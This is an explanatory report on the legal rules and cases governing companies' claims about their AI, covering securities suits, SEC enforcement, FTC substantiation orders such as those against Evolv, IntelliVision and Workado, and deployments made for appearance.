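| "Our AI cuts errors by 40 percent." | Statement of fact | Whether the figure is accurate and complete enough not to mislead |
| "Our AI delivers meaningful improvements in care." | Puffery | The praise is too vague to support a claim |
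| "We believe our AI cuts errors by 40 percent." | Opinion | Whether the executives believed it and had the basis that readers would expect |
| "We expect our AI to cut errors by 40 percent by 2028." | Forecast | Whether the vendor gave meaningful warnings, or knew the forecast was false |

Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. A judge applied this idea to statements by UiPath, which sells software that automates office tasks. According to A&O Shearman's *SDNY Dismisses Securities Fraud Claims Against AI Company* (2025), the judge held that phrases such as "meaningful outcomes" and "larger, more strategic deals" were puffery or too general to verify. He considered "better execution" and improved "deal quality" closer calls. It is hard to predict which statements a court will consider puffery, although a claim that includes a number is usually treated as factual.

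The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, said it believed its contracts were legal, and investors sued under Section 11 after the government challenged some of them. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it does not hold the opinion, if the opinion includes a false statement of fact, or if the opinion is misleading because the company left out facts about its basis.

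The vendor therefore gains little by adding "we believe" if nobody has measured the error rate, because an investor would expect a company that gives such a precise figure to have tested its software. The phrase helps more if the vendor tested the software carefully, disclosed the method and reached a conclusion that another expert might dispute.

In private lawsuits, a legal safe harbor protects some forecasts by public companies. A company is generally protected if it identifies a statement as a forecast and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It is also protected if the investors cannot prove that it actually knew the forecast was false. The safe harbor does not apply to SEC lawsuits or to initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. It also does not cover claims about the present. If a company says "our AI already cuts errors by 40 percent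 and will do better next year," the safe harbor can protect only the prediction about next year.

A warning can mislead investors if it describes a problem as possible when it has already happened. But in May 2026, a federal appeals court in New York rejected a rule that would make every such warning grounds for a lawsuit. The case, *Smith v. The Gap*, concerned unsold plus-size clothing. According to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026), the court reasoned that clothing retailers regularly misjudge demand, so investors would not take a general warning to mean that Gap had avoided the problem. The court distinguished such common risks from specific events.

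An AI vendor could make a similar argument about the warning "our software may make errors," because everyone knows software makes errors. The argument would be weaker if the vendor warned that hospitals "may" stop using its alerts after its three largest customers had switched them off.

These rules give companies a reason to avoid numbers. "Meaningful improvements in care" is safer for a vendor to claim than "40 percent," and the vendor can say it without having tested anything, but it is nearly useless to a hospital deciding whether to buy.

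### What investors have sued over

Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks securities class actions with Stanford Law School, counted 15 AI-related suits in the first half of 2026. They made up 13 percent of securities class actions in that period, excluding those about mergers. There were 16 AI-related suits in all of 2025, 15 in 2024 and 7 in 2023.

AI-related suits also accounted for $385 billion, or 73 percent, of the stock-market losses that Cornerstone Research measured. It calculates these losses by comparing a company's market value just before and just after the end of the period that the suit covers. Cornerstone Research cautions that this is not a measure of liability or damages, because a share price also responds to news unrelated to the suit.

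A few very large companies dominate such totals. When losses are measured from a company's highest market value during the period, two of the 15 AI-related suits accounted for $1,235 billion of the $1,349 billion total. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor who works on the count, made a similar point about the influence of "a small number of high-impact matters" in Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026).

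The 15 suits are not all about AI-washing. Seven were about developing AI for customers, and five involved data centers, where the complaint may be about construction or financing. Only two were solely about companies using AI to improve their existing products. The count shows that investors are suing more often over AI businesses, but not how many of those businesses exaggerated what their AI does.

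All 15 suits included claims under Section 10(b), and only one added a claim under Section 11. Most of these investors will therefore have to show scienter. Few of the suits are likely to reach a jury, because securities class actions rarely go to trial. Juries decided three in the first half of 2026, the first since 2024, and none was about a company's AI. Most of what courts have held about AI claims comes from rulings on motions to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes the investors' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would be enough to win.

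### CVS and the missing explanation

CVS Health is one of the largest providers of Medicare Advantage, private health plans for people covered by the federal Medicare program. Pension funds that bought its shares allege that it secretly used AI to target and reject expensive requests for post-acute care, such as rehabilitation after a hospital stay. They say the algorithms denied claims based on cost instead of medical need, according to *Louisiana Sheriffs Pension and Relief Fund v. CVS Health Corporation, et al*, a case summary by BLB&G, a law firm representing the funds.

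On August 27, 2026, Judge Margaret Garnett of the federal court in Manhattan allowed part of the lawsuit to proceed. BFA (2026), another law firm for the investors, quoted her as writing that prior authorizations (an insurer's approvals of care before the patient receives it) and automated AI reviews had "yielded a whopping $1.1 billion in savings." She noted that CVS had nevertheless named other specific factors as the main drivers of its success. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* described the surviving claims as "actionable half-truths."

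CVS got into trouble because it told investors which factors had produced its profits but left out $1.1 billion in savings, an omission that could make the explanation misleading. If it had published only the profits, the investors would have had difficulty under *Macquarie*, because they would have been complaining about silence. The same reasoning could apply to any company that credits its staff or its strategy for results that depend heavily on AI.

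The ruling does not establish that CVS misled anyone. CVS argued that the after-effects of the pandemic, which other insurers also faced, explained its denials and its financial performance, according to Mealey's *Insurer Says COVID Fallout, Not AI Scheme, Behind Securities' Class Allegations* (2025). The $1.1 billion combines AI with ordinary prior authorization, so the part due to AI could be much smaller. The judge declined in October to reconsider her decision, and both sides have until June 2027 to gather evidence.

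The investors will also have to connect their losses to the alleged half-truths. CVS shares fell about 17 percent in May 2024, when the company reported higher medical costs and lowered its forecast. The investors say costs rose because CVS was phasing out the algorithms and had to pay for care it had previously refused. CVS can answer that patients everywhere were seeking more care. The shares fell another 5 percent that October, after a Senate subcommittee published findings about the denials. But CVS also announced its chief executive's departure at about the same time, so the investors will have to separate the two effects.

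If the allegations are true, CVS denied care to people who were entitled to it, but this lawsuit can compensate only shareholders. CVS could have avoided the alleged half-truths by telling investors that automated denials were saving it a lot of money, and still denied the same claims.

### UiPath and other dismissals

UiPath defeated two investor lawsuits. The suit that produced the puffery ruling was mainly about sales, although UiPath had presented itself as an AI-powered business. Investors said the company had misled them about a turnaround strategy. *In re UiPath Securities Litigation*, by the investors' lawyers at BFA, describes claims that UiPath had changed its sales incentives in a way that discouraged the long contracts it said it wanted.

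Judge John Cronan dismissed the suit in July 2025 but let the investors try again. They had argued that the executives had access to information contradicting their public statements but, according to A&O Shearman, did not identify reports that directly contradicted those statements. The judge also found that a wish to hide past mistakes or keep one's job was too common among executives to indicate fraud.

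The investors also cited the chief executive's later remark that certain investments had "fallen short." The judge found this too vague to reveal that earlier statements about those investments had been false. He dismissed the suit for good in September 2026. Law360's *Software Co. UiPath Beats Investor Suit Over Sales For Good* reported that the revised complaint had not fixed the earlier problems and did not show that the defendants had intentionally inflated the share price.

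A separate suit was closer to AI-washing. It concerned UiPath's technology, market share and competition, according to Law360's *Severt et al v. UiPath, Inc. et al*. Judge Denise Cote dismissed some of the claims in November 2024 and the rest in October 2025. Davis Polk (2025), the firm that defended UiPath, said she found that none of the statements were materially misleading or made with scienter.

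In April 2026, a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed an investor's suit accusing a data engineering company of misstating what its AI could do, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2026). The judge found that the investor had not adequately alleged that the statements were false, that the company acted with scienter, or that the statements caused a loss.

A dismissal like this may mean only that the investor lacked evidence at the start of the case, so it does not show that the company's AI works. Outsiders seldom have a vendor's test results. The CVS investors were unusual because they could draw on a Senate investigation.

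### Suits that went forward

Upstart uses AI to help lenders decide who should get a loan. Investors sued after rising interest rates hurt its business, saying that it had exaggerated how well its model would perform in those conditions. In 2023, a federal judge in Ohio allowed part of the case to proceed. The surviving claims concerned statements comparing the model's performance with that of traditional credit scoring, including a statement that the model could approve more borrowers at lower rates without increasing losses. Such statements are specific enough to check against loan records, unlike general praise for an advanced model.

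GigaCloud, which runs an online wholesale marketplace for furniture and other bulky goods, told investors that it used AI in its business. Investors alleged that this was untrue. In 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed their Section 10(b) claims because they had not adequately alleged scienter. He let their Section 11 claims proceed because that section covers false statements in a registration statement and does not require investors to show what the issuer knew. A careless claim about AI is therefore riskier when a company first sells shares to the public than in a later interview.

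Large companies with real AI products also face lawsuits. In August 2026, shareholders sued Microsoft in federal court in Washington State. According to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*, they allege that executives promoted the success of Microsoft's AI products and its partnership with OpenAI while the company was falling behind other developers and violating copyright law to train its models. Microsoft could argue that general praise for its products is puffery. The investors will have a stronger case if they can identify specific statements about usage or sales that conflicted with internal figures.

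### SEC enforcement since 2025

The SEC can bring these cases without a special AI rule. In June 2024, its staff advised that existing disclosure requirements could apply to AI and said they would look at whether companies had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) noted that this advice created no new obligations.

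SEC staff can also question a company without suing it. Mayme Donohue, a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, wrote that the staff sent comment letters in 2025 asking companies for more detail about how they developed and validated their AI, which suppliers they depended on and what the AI actually did. Such a letter might lead a company to correct a statement before many investors have relied on it, but it does not require the company to run any tests it hasn't already run.

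In February 2025, the SEC formed the Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, a team of about 30 fraud specialists and lawyers. One of its priorities is fraud committed with new technologies such as AI. This could include a criminal using AI to imitate a stockbroker, which is a different problem from a company lying about its AI.

The SEC has meanwhile been bringing fewer cases. It brought 583 enforcement actions in fiscal 2024, 456 in fiscal 2025 and 348 in fiscal 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The fall was much steeper for public companies. Renshaw, Rivett and colleagues (2026), in *Current Developments in SEC Enforcement for Public Companies*, reported that the SEC brought 56 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2025, but only four after the change of administration on January 20.

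That comparison exaggerates the change. The SEC said that its previous leadership had rushed to file cases before the presidential inauguration, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It also said that fraud cases, which it now emphasizes, can take two years or more to produce results. But the agency also has less capacity. Renshaw and colleagues report that it lost nearly 20 percent of its full-time staff, and Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reported that hundreds of enforcement employees had left over two years.

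Jones Day's *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure* (2026) also found a shift toward cases alleging intentional deception. All seven cases it counted about accounting or disclosure by public companies and their executives, from January 2025 to the end of that fiscal year, made that allegation. The firm expected the SEC to lose interest in unintentionally imperfect disclosures, and to charge negligence mainly as a compromise when the evidence of intent was borderline.

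The Presto settlement came on January 14, 2025, six days before the change of administration. The SEC might be less likely to bring a similar case today, since Presto was a public company charged with negligence. But the agency has not abandoned negligence charges in AI cases. In August 2026, it charged GenesisAI, the start-up with the failed AI marketplace, only with negligence.

David Woodcock, who became the SEC's enforcement director in May 2026, has since turned his attention to AI companies' disclosures. He told Reuters in an October 30 interview that the agency wanted investors to have accurate information about material matters, and that where companies did not provide it, "enforcement will be present." Prentice (2026), in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, linked the remarks to investors' worries about an AI bubble and circular deals, in which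 AI companies and their suppliers invest in one another and buy one another's products. Woodcock did not name any company under examination, and his concern about financial risks may lead to cases that have little to do with whether an AI product works.

### Whom the SEC has sued

The SEC's current leaders would say that the agency focuses its AI cases on real fraud by people who stole from or lied to investors, especially members of the public, and avoids fining shareholders for a company's careless wording. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins has long argued that corporate penalties hurt shareholders and deter little. A critic would answer that the agency is picking easy targets while large companies make exaggerated AI claims that reach far more people.

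The list of defendants supports both views. If the allegations against Cryptoaiml, TSAI Pro, Nathan Fuller and Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, are true, few people would object to the SEC spending time on those cases.

But none of these defendants was a large company with a working AI business, nor was Presto or GenesisAI, whose businesses were failing or had failed by the time the SEC acted. Investors, rather than the SEC, brought the claims against CVS and Microsoft.

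The SEC may have found more fraud at failing companies because they commit more of it. A start-up running out of money has a stronger motive to invent an automation rate, while a large company has lawyers who check its filings. Fraud is also easier to discover when a company fails, because employees leave and investors who lost money complain. The list cannot show which explanation matters more, because nobody has checked a random sample of AI claims from large and small companies.

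After prosecutors charged Saniger, White & Case wrote in *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* that the contrast between his case and Presto's settlement suggested the Justice Department was growing more confident about AI. But the firm represented Presto, and the stronger evidence of intent against Saniger could explain the contrast without any change in policy.

The sepsis-alert vendor with the mislabeled spreadsheet would probably escape fraud investigators' attention, because it has a real product and paying customers, and nobody there meant to lie. A fake trading platform is a much better target for them. But the vendor's error concerns patient care, and it would lead hospitals to expect a reduction in late cases four times as large as most of them got.

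### When an AI developer may have said too little

These rules are harder to apply to companies that build the most advanced AI, because they may have reasons to understate what it can do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a safety policy with a threshold for progress that AI itself accelerates. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up.

In its amended S-1 registration statement of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

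Five days earlier, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, had published its own assessment after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. In a separate review that month, METR judged that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had understated the acceleration.

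Understating a company's prospects can mislead investors. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a company that had denied being in merger talks. Shareholders sued because they had believed the denial and sold too cheaply. Similarly, an early investor who sells shares in an AI developer after reading that its progress is ordinary may miss out on a large gain.

When a company understates its AI progress, investors may sell their shares too cheaply. The understatement can also harm buyers, because faster progress can bring costs such as expensive safeguards, delayed releases and new regulation. A buyer who thinks these costs are several years away may pay too much.

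Section 11 covers only the registration statement, which Anthropic filed in November, so a misleading sentence in its separate August risk report would not violate it. An investor could try to challenge the risk report under Rule 10b-5, but would have to show scienter and a connection to a purchase or sale of securities. METR's criticism of the report does not establish either one.

The November filing disclosed the most important fact, that Anthropic had met its threshold. An investor challenging the filing would probably focus on its explanation that the company was relying on expectations instead of observations. That explanation is partly a judgment, so under *Omnicare* Anthropic could be liable if it did not believe the explanation or if leaving out facts made it misleading. METR's estimate would help the investor because it came from the company's own data. But Anthropic could reply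 that improvement on well-specified tasks is only part of progress in AI, and that experts can reasonably disagree about whether current models have already caused the speed-up.

Outsiders would struggle to settle this dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers accelerate. That is a plausible reason to withhold it, and publishing it might make AI development more dangerous. But without it, a buyer of the shares has to rely on Anthropic's account and METR's summary.

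Under Section 11, investors would not have to prove scienter. If the filing is for an initial public offering, Anthropic also could not use the safe harbor for forecasts, although courts sometimes excuse a forecast that comes with clear warnings. But investors would have to show that their shares were issued under the registration statement they are challenging. In March 2026, the federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of a claim against Barclays because the investors could not do this, according to Cornerstone Research. This becomes harder once employees and early investors start selling other shares on the same market.

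## Claims made without evidence to support them

US advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim before making it, a requirement lawyers call substantiation. The FTC enforces this rule, which covers some AI claims that would survive a securities lawsuit.

### The reasonable basis rule

In a 1972 case about Pfizer's advertising for Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment, the FTC announced the rule that an advertiser needs a "reasonable basis" for a claim before publishing it. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, an early law review note on the decision, the FTC warned that an unsupported claim would break the law even if it was true.

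The FTC (1984) explained in a policy statement it still cites that a factual claim implies the advertiser has good reason to believe it, and that consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew the advertiser did not. An advertiser with no evidence therefore misleads consumers about the evidence, even if the product works.

An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have the tests. If an ad doesn't indicate how much evidence the company has, the FTC considers six points, often called the Pfizer factors:

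- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if the claim is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

Most of these factors suggest that the imaginary vendor needs careful testing to support its claim that its software catches 85 percent of sepsis cases. Patients can die if the figure is wrong, and hospitals already keep the records needed to check it. A claim that the software takes an afternoon to install would need much less support.

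FTC settlements usually require "competent and reliable evidence" for future claims. This means tests, studies or other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated it objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. Some orders also require the company to consider all the relevant evidence, so it cannot rely on a favorable test and ignore unfavorable ones.

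In a substantiation case, the FTC must show that a company made a claim without adequate evidence. Unlike an investor who sues for securities fraud, it does not have to prove that the claim was false or that the company acted with scienter. It can also demand the company's test results during a nonpublic investigation.

Testing a claim after publishing it does not excuse a company for publishing it without evidence. But if the claim proves true, the FTC may decide not to sue, or may accept a narrower order. Only the government can enforce the FTC Act, so a hospital that bought software because of an unsupported figure cannot sue under it.

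### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells Express, a walk-through scanner meant to tell weapons from harmless objects. The FTC said more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners and school systems made up half of Evolv's business. In November 2024, the agency alleged that Evolv had misled customers by claiming that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items, and cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors.

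According to the FTC's complaint, the scanners missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, a seven-inch knife got past a scanner at a New York school, and someone used it to stab a student. School officials then made the scanner more sensitive, and its false alarm rate doubled to 50 percent, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*.

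A scanner set to be more sensitive catches more knives but also raises more false alarms over harmless items such as water bottles, so a detection rate is not very informative without the false alarm rate at the same setting. Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 but told customers that it would still miss some knives, would raise more false alarms and might require extra staff.

Staffing a school's scanners can cost more than the scanners themselves. KSL reported that the Granite School District in Utah paid $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for security staff to run the machines, so over the lease the staff would cost more than three times as much as the scanners. The district called the scanners an "effective deterrent" and said that fewer students were bringing weapons. That may be true, but an ordinary metal detector might also deter students from bringing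 knives.

Evolv advertised a test report from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by a "fully independent third party." The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarizes the FTC's allegation that Evolv helped design the experiment and worked with the center to remove negative information from the report. If so, the report was not the objective evaluation Evolv advertised.

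Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for any future claim about detection, false alarms, labor costs or its use of AI. Evolv also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

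The right to cancel excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying. It also excluded schools that bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after they began using the first ones. The order does not explain these exclusions, but the FTC may have assumed that such schools had seen for themselves how well the scanners worked. A month's pilot would reveal false alarms but would be much less likely to reveal missed knives, because guards seldom learn about a knife that the scanner missed. To measure how often the scanners miss knives, the school would have to send testers through with them.

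Schools that canceled could stop future payments but got no refunds. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chairman, explained that a 2021 Supreme Court decision prevents the agency from obtaining money for past violations under the provision it used against Evolv. Commissioner Holyoak objected to letting schools cancel at all because she thought it rewrote existing contracts.

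Evolv said the FTC had challenged only its past marketing, not the "core efficacy" of its products, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. The order lets Evolv keep selling the same scanners and requires evidence only for its claims about them. But the complaint was partly about efficacy, since it described weapons the scanners had missed. Many customers seem to have been satisfied anyway, and Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* described schools staying with the company.

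### IntelliVision's facial recognition

IntelliVision makes facial recognition software that its parent company has built into home security systems. Residents scan their faces to get access. The software can fail by rejecting a resident or accepting a stranger.

From late 2018 to early 2024, IntelliVision claimed on its website that its software had "zero gender or racial bias." It also told business customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against IntelliVision, the company had no tests to support either claim.

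Public test results were evidence against IntelliVision's claims. The company had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests facial recognition. NIST found that their error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. As of December 2023, none of them ranked among the 100 algorithms in NIST's tests that least often failed to recognize that two images showed the same person.

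IntelliVision also claimed that it had trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images. Altered copies can prepare software for different lighting or camera angles, but they do not add new people to the training data.

The FTC alleged that the claims about accuracy and training were false, and that the claims about bias were false or misleading, "or were not substantiated." This wording let the agency pursue the bias claims without having to prove that the software was biased.

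It also avoided a dispute about what bias means. In his statement, Ferguson wrote that people could reasonably define bias by the developers' intentions, by differences in error rates, or in other ways. He argued that because IntelliVision had not said which definition it meant, it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation. One of those was equal error rates for all groups, which the software did not have.

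The FTC voted 5 to 0 to approve the final order against IntelliVision, which normally lasts 20 years. The *Decision and Order* requires "competent and reliable testing," so an expert's opinion alone would not be enough to support a claim about accuracy or bias. IntelliVision must record how many images and different people each test used, and how it altered the images. These records would show whether a test of a million images involved only a few thousand people.

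### Workado's AI detector

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. It advertised the tool as 98.3 percent accurate and charged $49 a month for unlimited use. The FTC's *Complaint* against Workado noted that mistakes by such tools can lead to students being wrongly accused of cheating.

Students in Norway, not Workado, had developed the underlying AI model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3 percent figure came from their tests on academic text. Workado sold the detector mainly for checking marketing and other everyday writing, but never tested it on that kind of text.

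The students had tested the model on a mix of non-academic human and AI text, and they published the results. The model's best accuracy was 74.5 percent, and it recognized only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts. Anyone at Workado who read the rest of the results would have seen that the advertised figure did not apply to its customers.

The two lower figures measure different things. Accuracy is the share of all texts, human and AI, that the detector classified correctly, while 53.2 percent is the share of AI texts it classified correctly. The FTC wrongly described 53 percent as the accuracy rate when it announced the case. In its complaint, the FTC used the figure correctly but said the detector would do "barely better than a coin toss" at telling users whether others would spot their AI-written text.

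The FTC's comparison of the detector to a coin toss is unfair. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector recognized about 96 percent of the human texts. A coin toss would mislabel half of them. The detector would have been much less likely to flag an honest student's work than the comparison suggests, but nearly useless to an editor trying to catch AI-written articles.

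The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence whenever it makes a claim about how well its products detect AI content. Workado must also keep records explaining why its test data suits the product's expected uses. The records requirement addresses Workado's main mistake. A hospital software vendor could make the same mistake by advertising results from large teaching hospitals to small rural ones.

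The order does not require Workado to run or publish any tests if it makes no claims. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing. The second group also wanted Workado to disclose on its website how well its detector works. The FTC declined, saying the order already addressed the conduct in the complaint.

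The FTC had apparently considered requiring some public disclosure. Its *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence within a day of making a claim. The final order still mentions a provision on public statements but does not contain one.

### Pieces and the one-in-100,000 claim

Pieces Technologies, which settled with Texas in 2024, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000 for its AI-written summaries of patients' records. Readers can calculate how many summaries would need to be checked to test that claim.

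Let *p* be the chance that a summary contains a severe error. If errors occur independently, the chance of finding none in *n* summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians often set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the severe error rate is approximately 3/*n* when the rate is small. With any higher rate, reviewers would find no severe errors less than 5 percent of the time. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error.

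Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. The table shows how many severe errors 5.4 million summaries could contain, depending on the size of the test.

| Summaries checked, with no severe errors | Upper bound on the error rate | Severe errors in 5.4 million summaries at that rate |
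|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 16,200 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,667 | 3,240 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 540 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 54 |

If a nurse needed two minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, checking 300,000 summaries would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for five people. Finding a single severe error would raise the number of summaries needed to support the claim to about 474,000. This could easily happen even if the vendor's claim were true. If the real rate were one in 200,000, half the advertised maximum, the chance of at least one severe error in 300,000 summaries would be 78 percent.

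The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every severe error. If they notice 80 percent, they need to review 375,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support the same claim.

Errors in patient summaries are unlikely to be independent. If the software lists an allergy the patient doesn't have on Monday, the mistake may enter the patient's notes and reappear in Tuesday's summary. If the 300,000 summaries come from 30,000 hospital stays, with ten summaries each, and all ten are always right or wrong together, reviewers have made only 30,000 independent checks, and the upper bound is one in 10,000.

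The truth probably lies between these extremes. Statisticians often divide the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of summaries in each stay and *r* measures how strongly their errors are correlated, from 0 to 1. With ten summaries per stay and an *r* of 0.5, the 300,000 summaries count as about 54,500 independent ones, and the upper bound is roughly one in 18,000. A sample from a single hospital, however large, also cannot show how the software handles another hospital's records.

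The definition of "severe" can change the result just as much. Suppose reviewers find 30 summaries with the wrong dose of a drug, and nurses caught all 30 before giving the drug. If an error is severe only when it injures a patient, the vendor can report no severe errors. If any wrong dose is severe, the rate is one in 10,000, ten times the advertised maximum. Under Ferguson's reasoning about "bias", a vendor that left "severe" undefined would need evidence for both interpretations.

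A hospital also needs to know whether the vendor's error rate is per statement or per summary. If each summary contains 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements means one per 5,000 summaries. At that rate, 5.4 million summaries would contain 1,080 severe errors, compared with 54 if the rate were one per 100,000 summaries.

The Texas settlement requires Pieces to explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. A hospital that reads the definition should still ask how many summaries the reviewers checked and how they chose them. The agreement lasts five years, but Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that Texas could end it after one year at the company's request.

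### FTC policy since 2024

In September 2024, the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases about deceptive or unfair uses of AI. Three of them concerned deceptive business opportunities, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The FTC later reversed itself in one of the other two, its case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool.

The FTC objected that subscribers could use Rytr's AI tool to produce fake customer reviews, but it did not accuse the company of exaggerating what its AI could do. Rytr agreed to stop offering a service for generating reviews. In July 2025, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency canceled the Rytr order that December.

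In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC reasoned that the original complaint had not identified any false review that someone had created with the tool and used. It also said it would continue to hold companies accountable for deceiving consumers about their AI's capabilities, so the reversal did not weaken the substantiation rule. The review covers all FTC orders, so the agency could reopen others, but Ferguson supported the cases against Evolv and IntelliVision and was chairman when the FTC finalized the Workado order.

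The FTC has continued to bring such cases under his leadership. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) counts more than a dozen AI-washing cases that the agency started in 2025, and reports that enforcement had not softened as of August 2026. Many of the recent cases involved claims made to other businesses, so a vendor needs evidence for the figures in a sales presentation to a hospital as well as for those it advertises to individual shoppers.

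The FTC has also charged companies that supplied others with deceptive marketing material. If a software developer gives a reseller a brochure with an invented detection rate, both companies could be liable when the reseller shows it to hospitals.

States can still act on their own. Alston & Bird noted that the White House issued an executive order in December 2025 aimed at state AI laws. But challenging AI-specific laws would not obviously prevent another case like the one against Pieces, which rested on a general consumer protection law.

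### Does the rule keep good products quiet?

Critics can object that strict substantiation rules, which are meant to protect buyers, also stop companies from making true claims. A start-up may have software that makes fewer than one severe error in 100,000 summaries, but be unable to pay five people to spend a year proving it. If it can't make the claim, hospitals may keep buying a worse product from a larger company that can afford the tests, and patients would be worse off.

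The Pfizer factors partly answer this objection because they include the cost of testing and the benefits of a true claim. Arnold & Porter's *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising* (2011) described the approach as essentially a cost-benefit analysis. A company would need less evidence for claims about a tool that drafts office memos than for claims about one that summarizes patients' records, since a mistake in a memo is less likely to injure anyone.

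The start-up can also make a smaller claim. If its reviewers found no severe errors in 5,000 summaries, it can say so and explain what it counted as severe. This is more useful to a hospital than a rate of one in 100,000 that the start-up had no way of knowing was true, and it requires no further checking.

The objection is stronger when a company cannot tell how much evidence is enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) noted that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing. The orders against Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado do not mention weighing the cost of tests, so a company that signs one may face a stricter standard than its competitors. A cautious vendor might therefore avoid numbers, as it might under securities law, and hospitals would learn less than from an honest report of a small test.

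## Why a company may deploy AI for how it looks

Laws against false and unsupported claims seldom apply to a company that describes its AI accurately but has a poor reason for using it. A deployment is signaling-driven if the company would not have made it, or would have tested it first, had it not cared how the deployment would look to investors, rivals or customers.

Suppose a publicly traded hospital chain plans to present its AI strategy to investors in March. In February, it turns on sepsis-alert software in all 12 of its hospitals without testing it on its own patients. The executives then truthfully tell investors that the software is running. The deployment is signaling-driven if the chain would have tested the software first had there been no presentation.

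The executives would be committing fraud if they announced software they knew was not running. They would be making an honest error if they tested the software, misread the results and believed it worked. They would be running a sensible experiment if they switched it on in one ward, told the nurses to keep up their usual rounds, and decided beforehand what results would make them stop.

A deployment is signaling-driven if the company would have acted differently without the attention it gets for using AI. Enjoying that attention isn't enough, since most companies do. Elsayed describes an extreme case called "symbolic implementation," in which a company adds a superficial feature to justify its AI branding, such as a basic ready-made model that changes no outcomes. But a signaling-driven deployment can still turn out well if the untested software happens to work.

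### Why appearances can pay

Economists use "signaling" for actions that reveal something outsiders cannot observe. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers could tell productive applicants from less productive ones before hiring them. In a version of his example, half the applicants do work worth 1 to an employer and half do work worth 2. Education does not improve anyone's work, but a unit of it costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, perhaps because the latter find studying easier.

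Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants would keep only 0.5 after the cost of studying, so they take the lower wage. More productive applicants, for whom studying costs less, would keep 1.25, so they study. Employers find that educated workers are more productive and keep paying them more. Yet if nobody could signal, employers would pay everyone the average of 1.5, and both groups would be better off.

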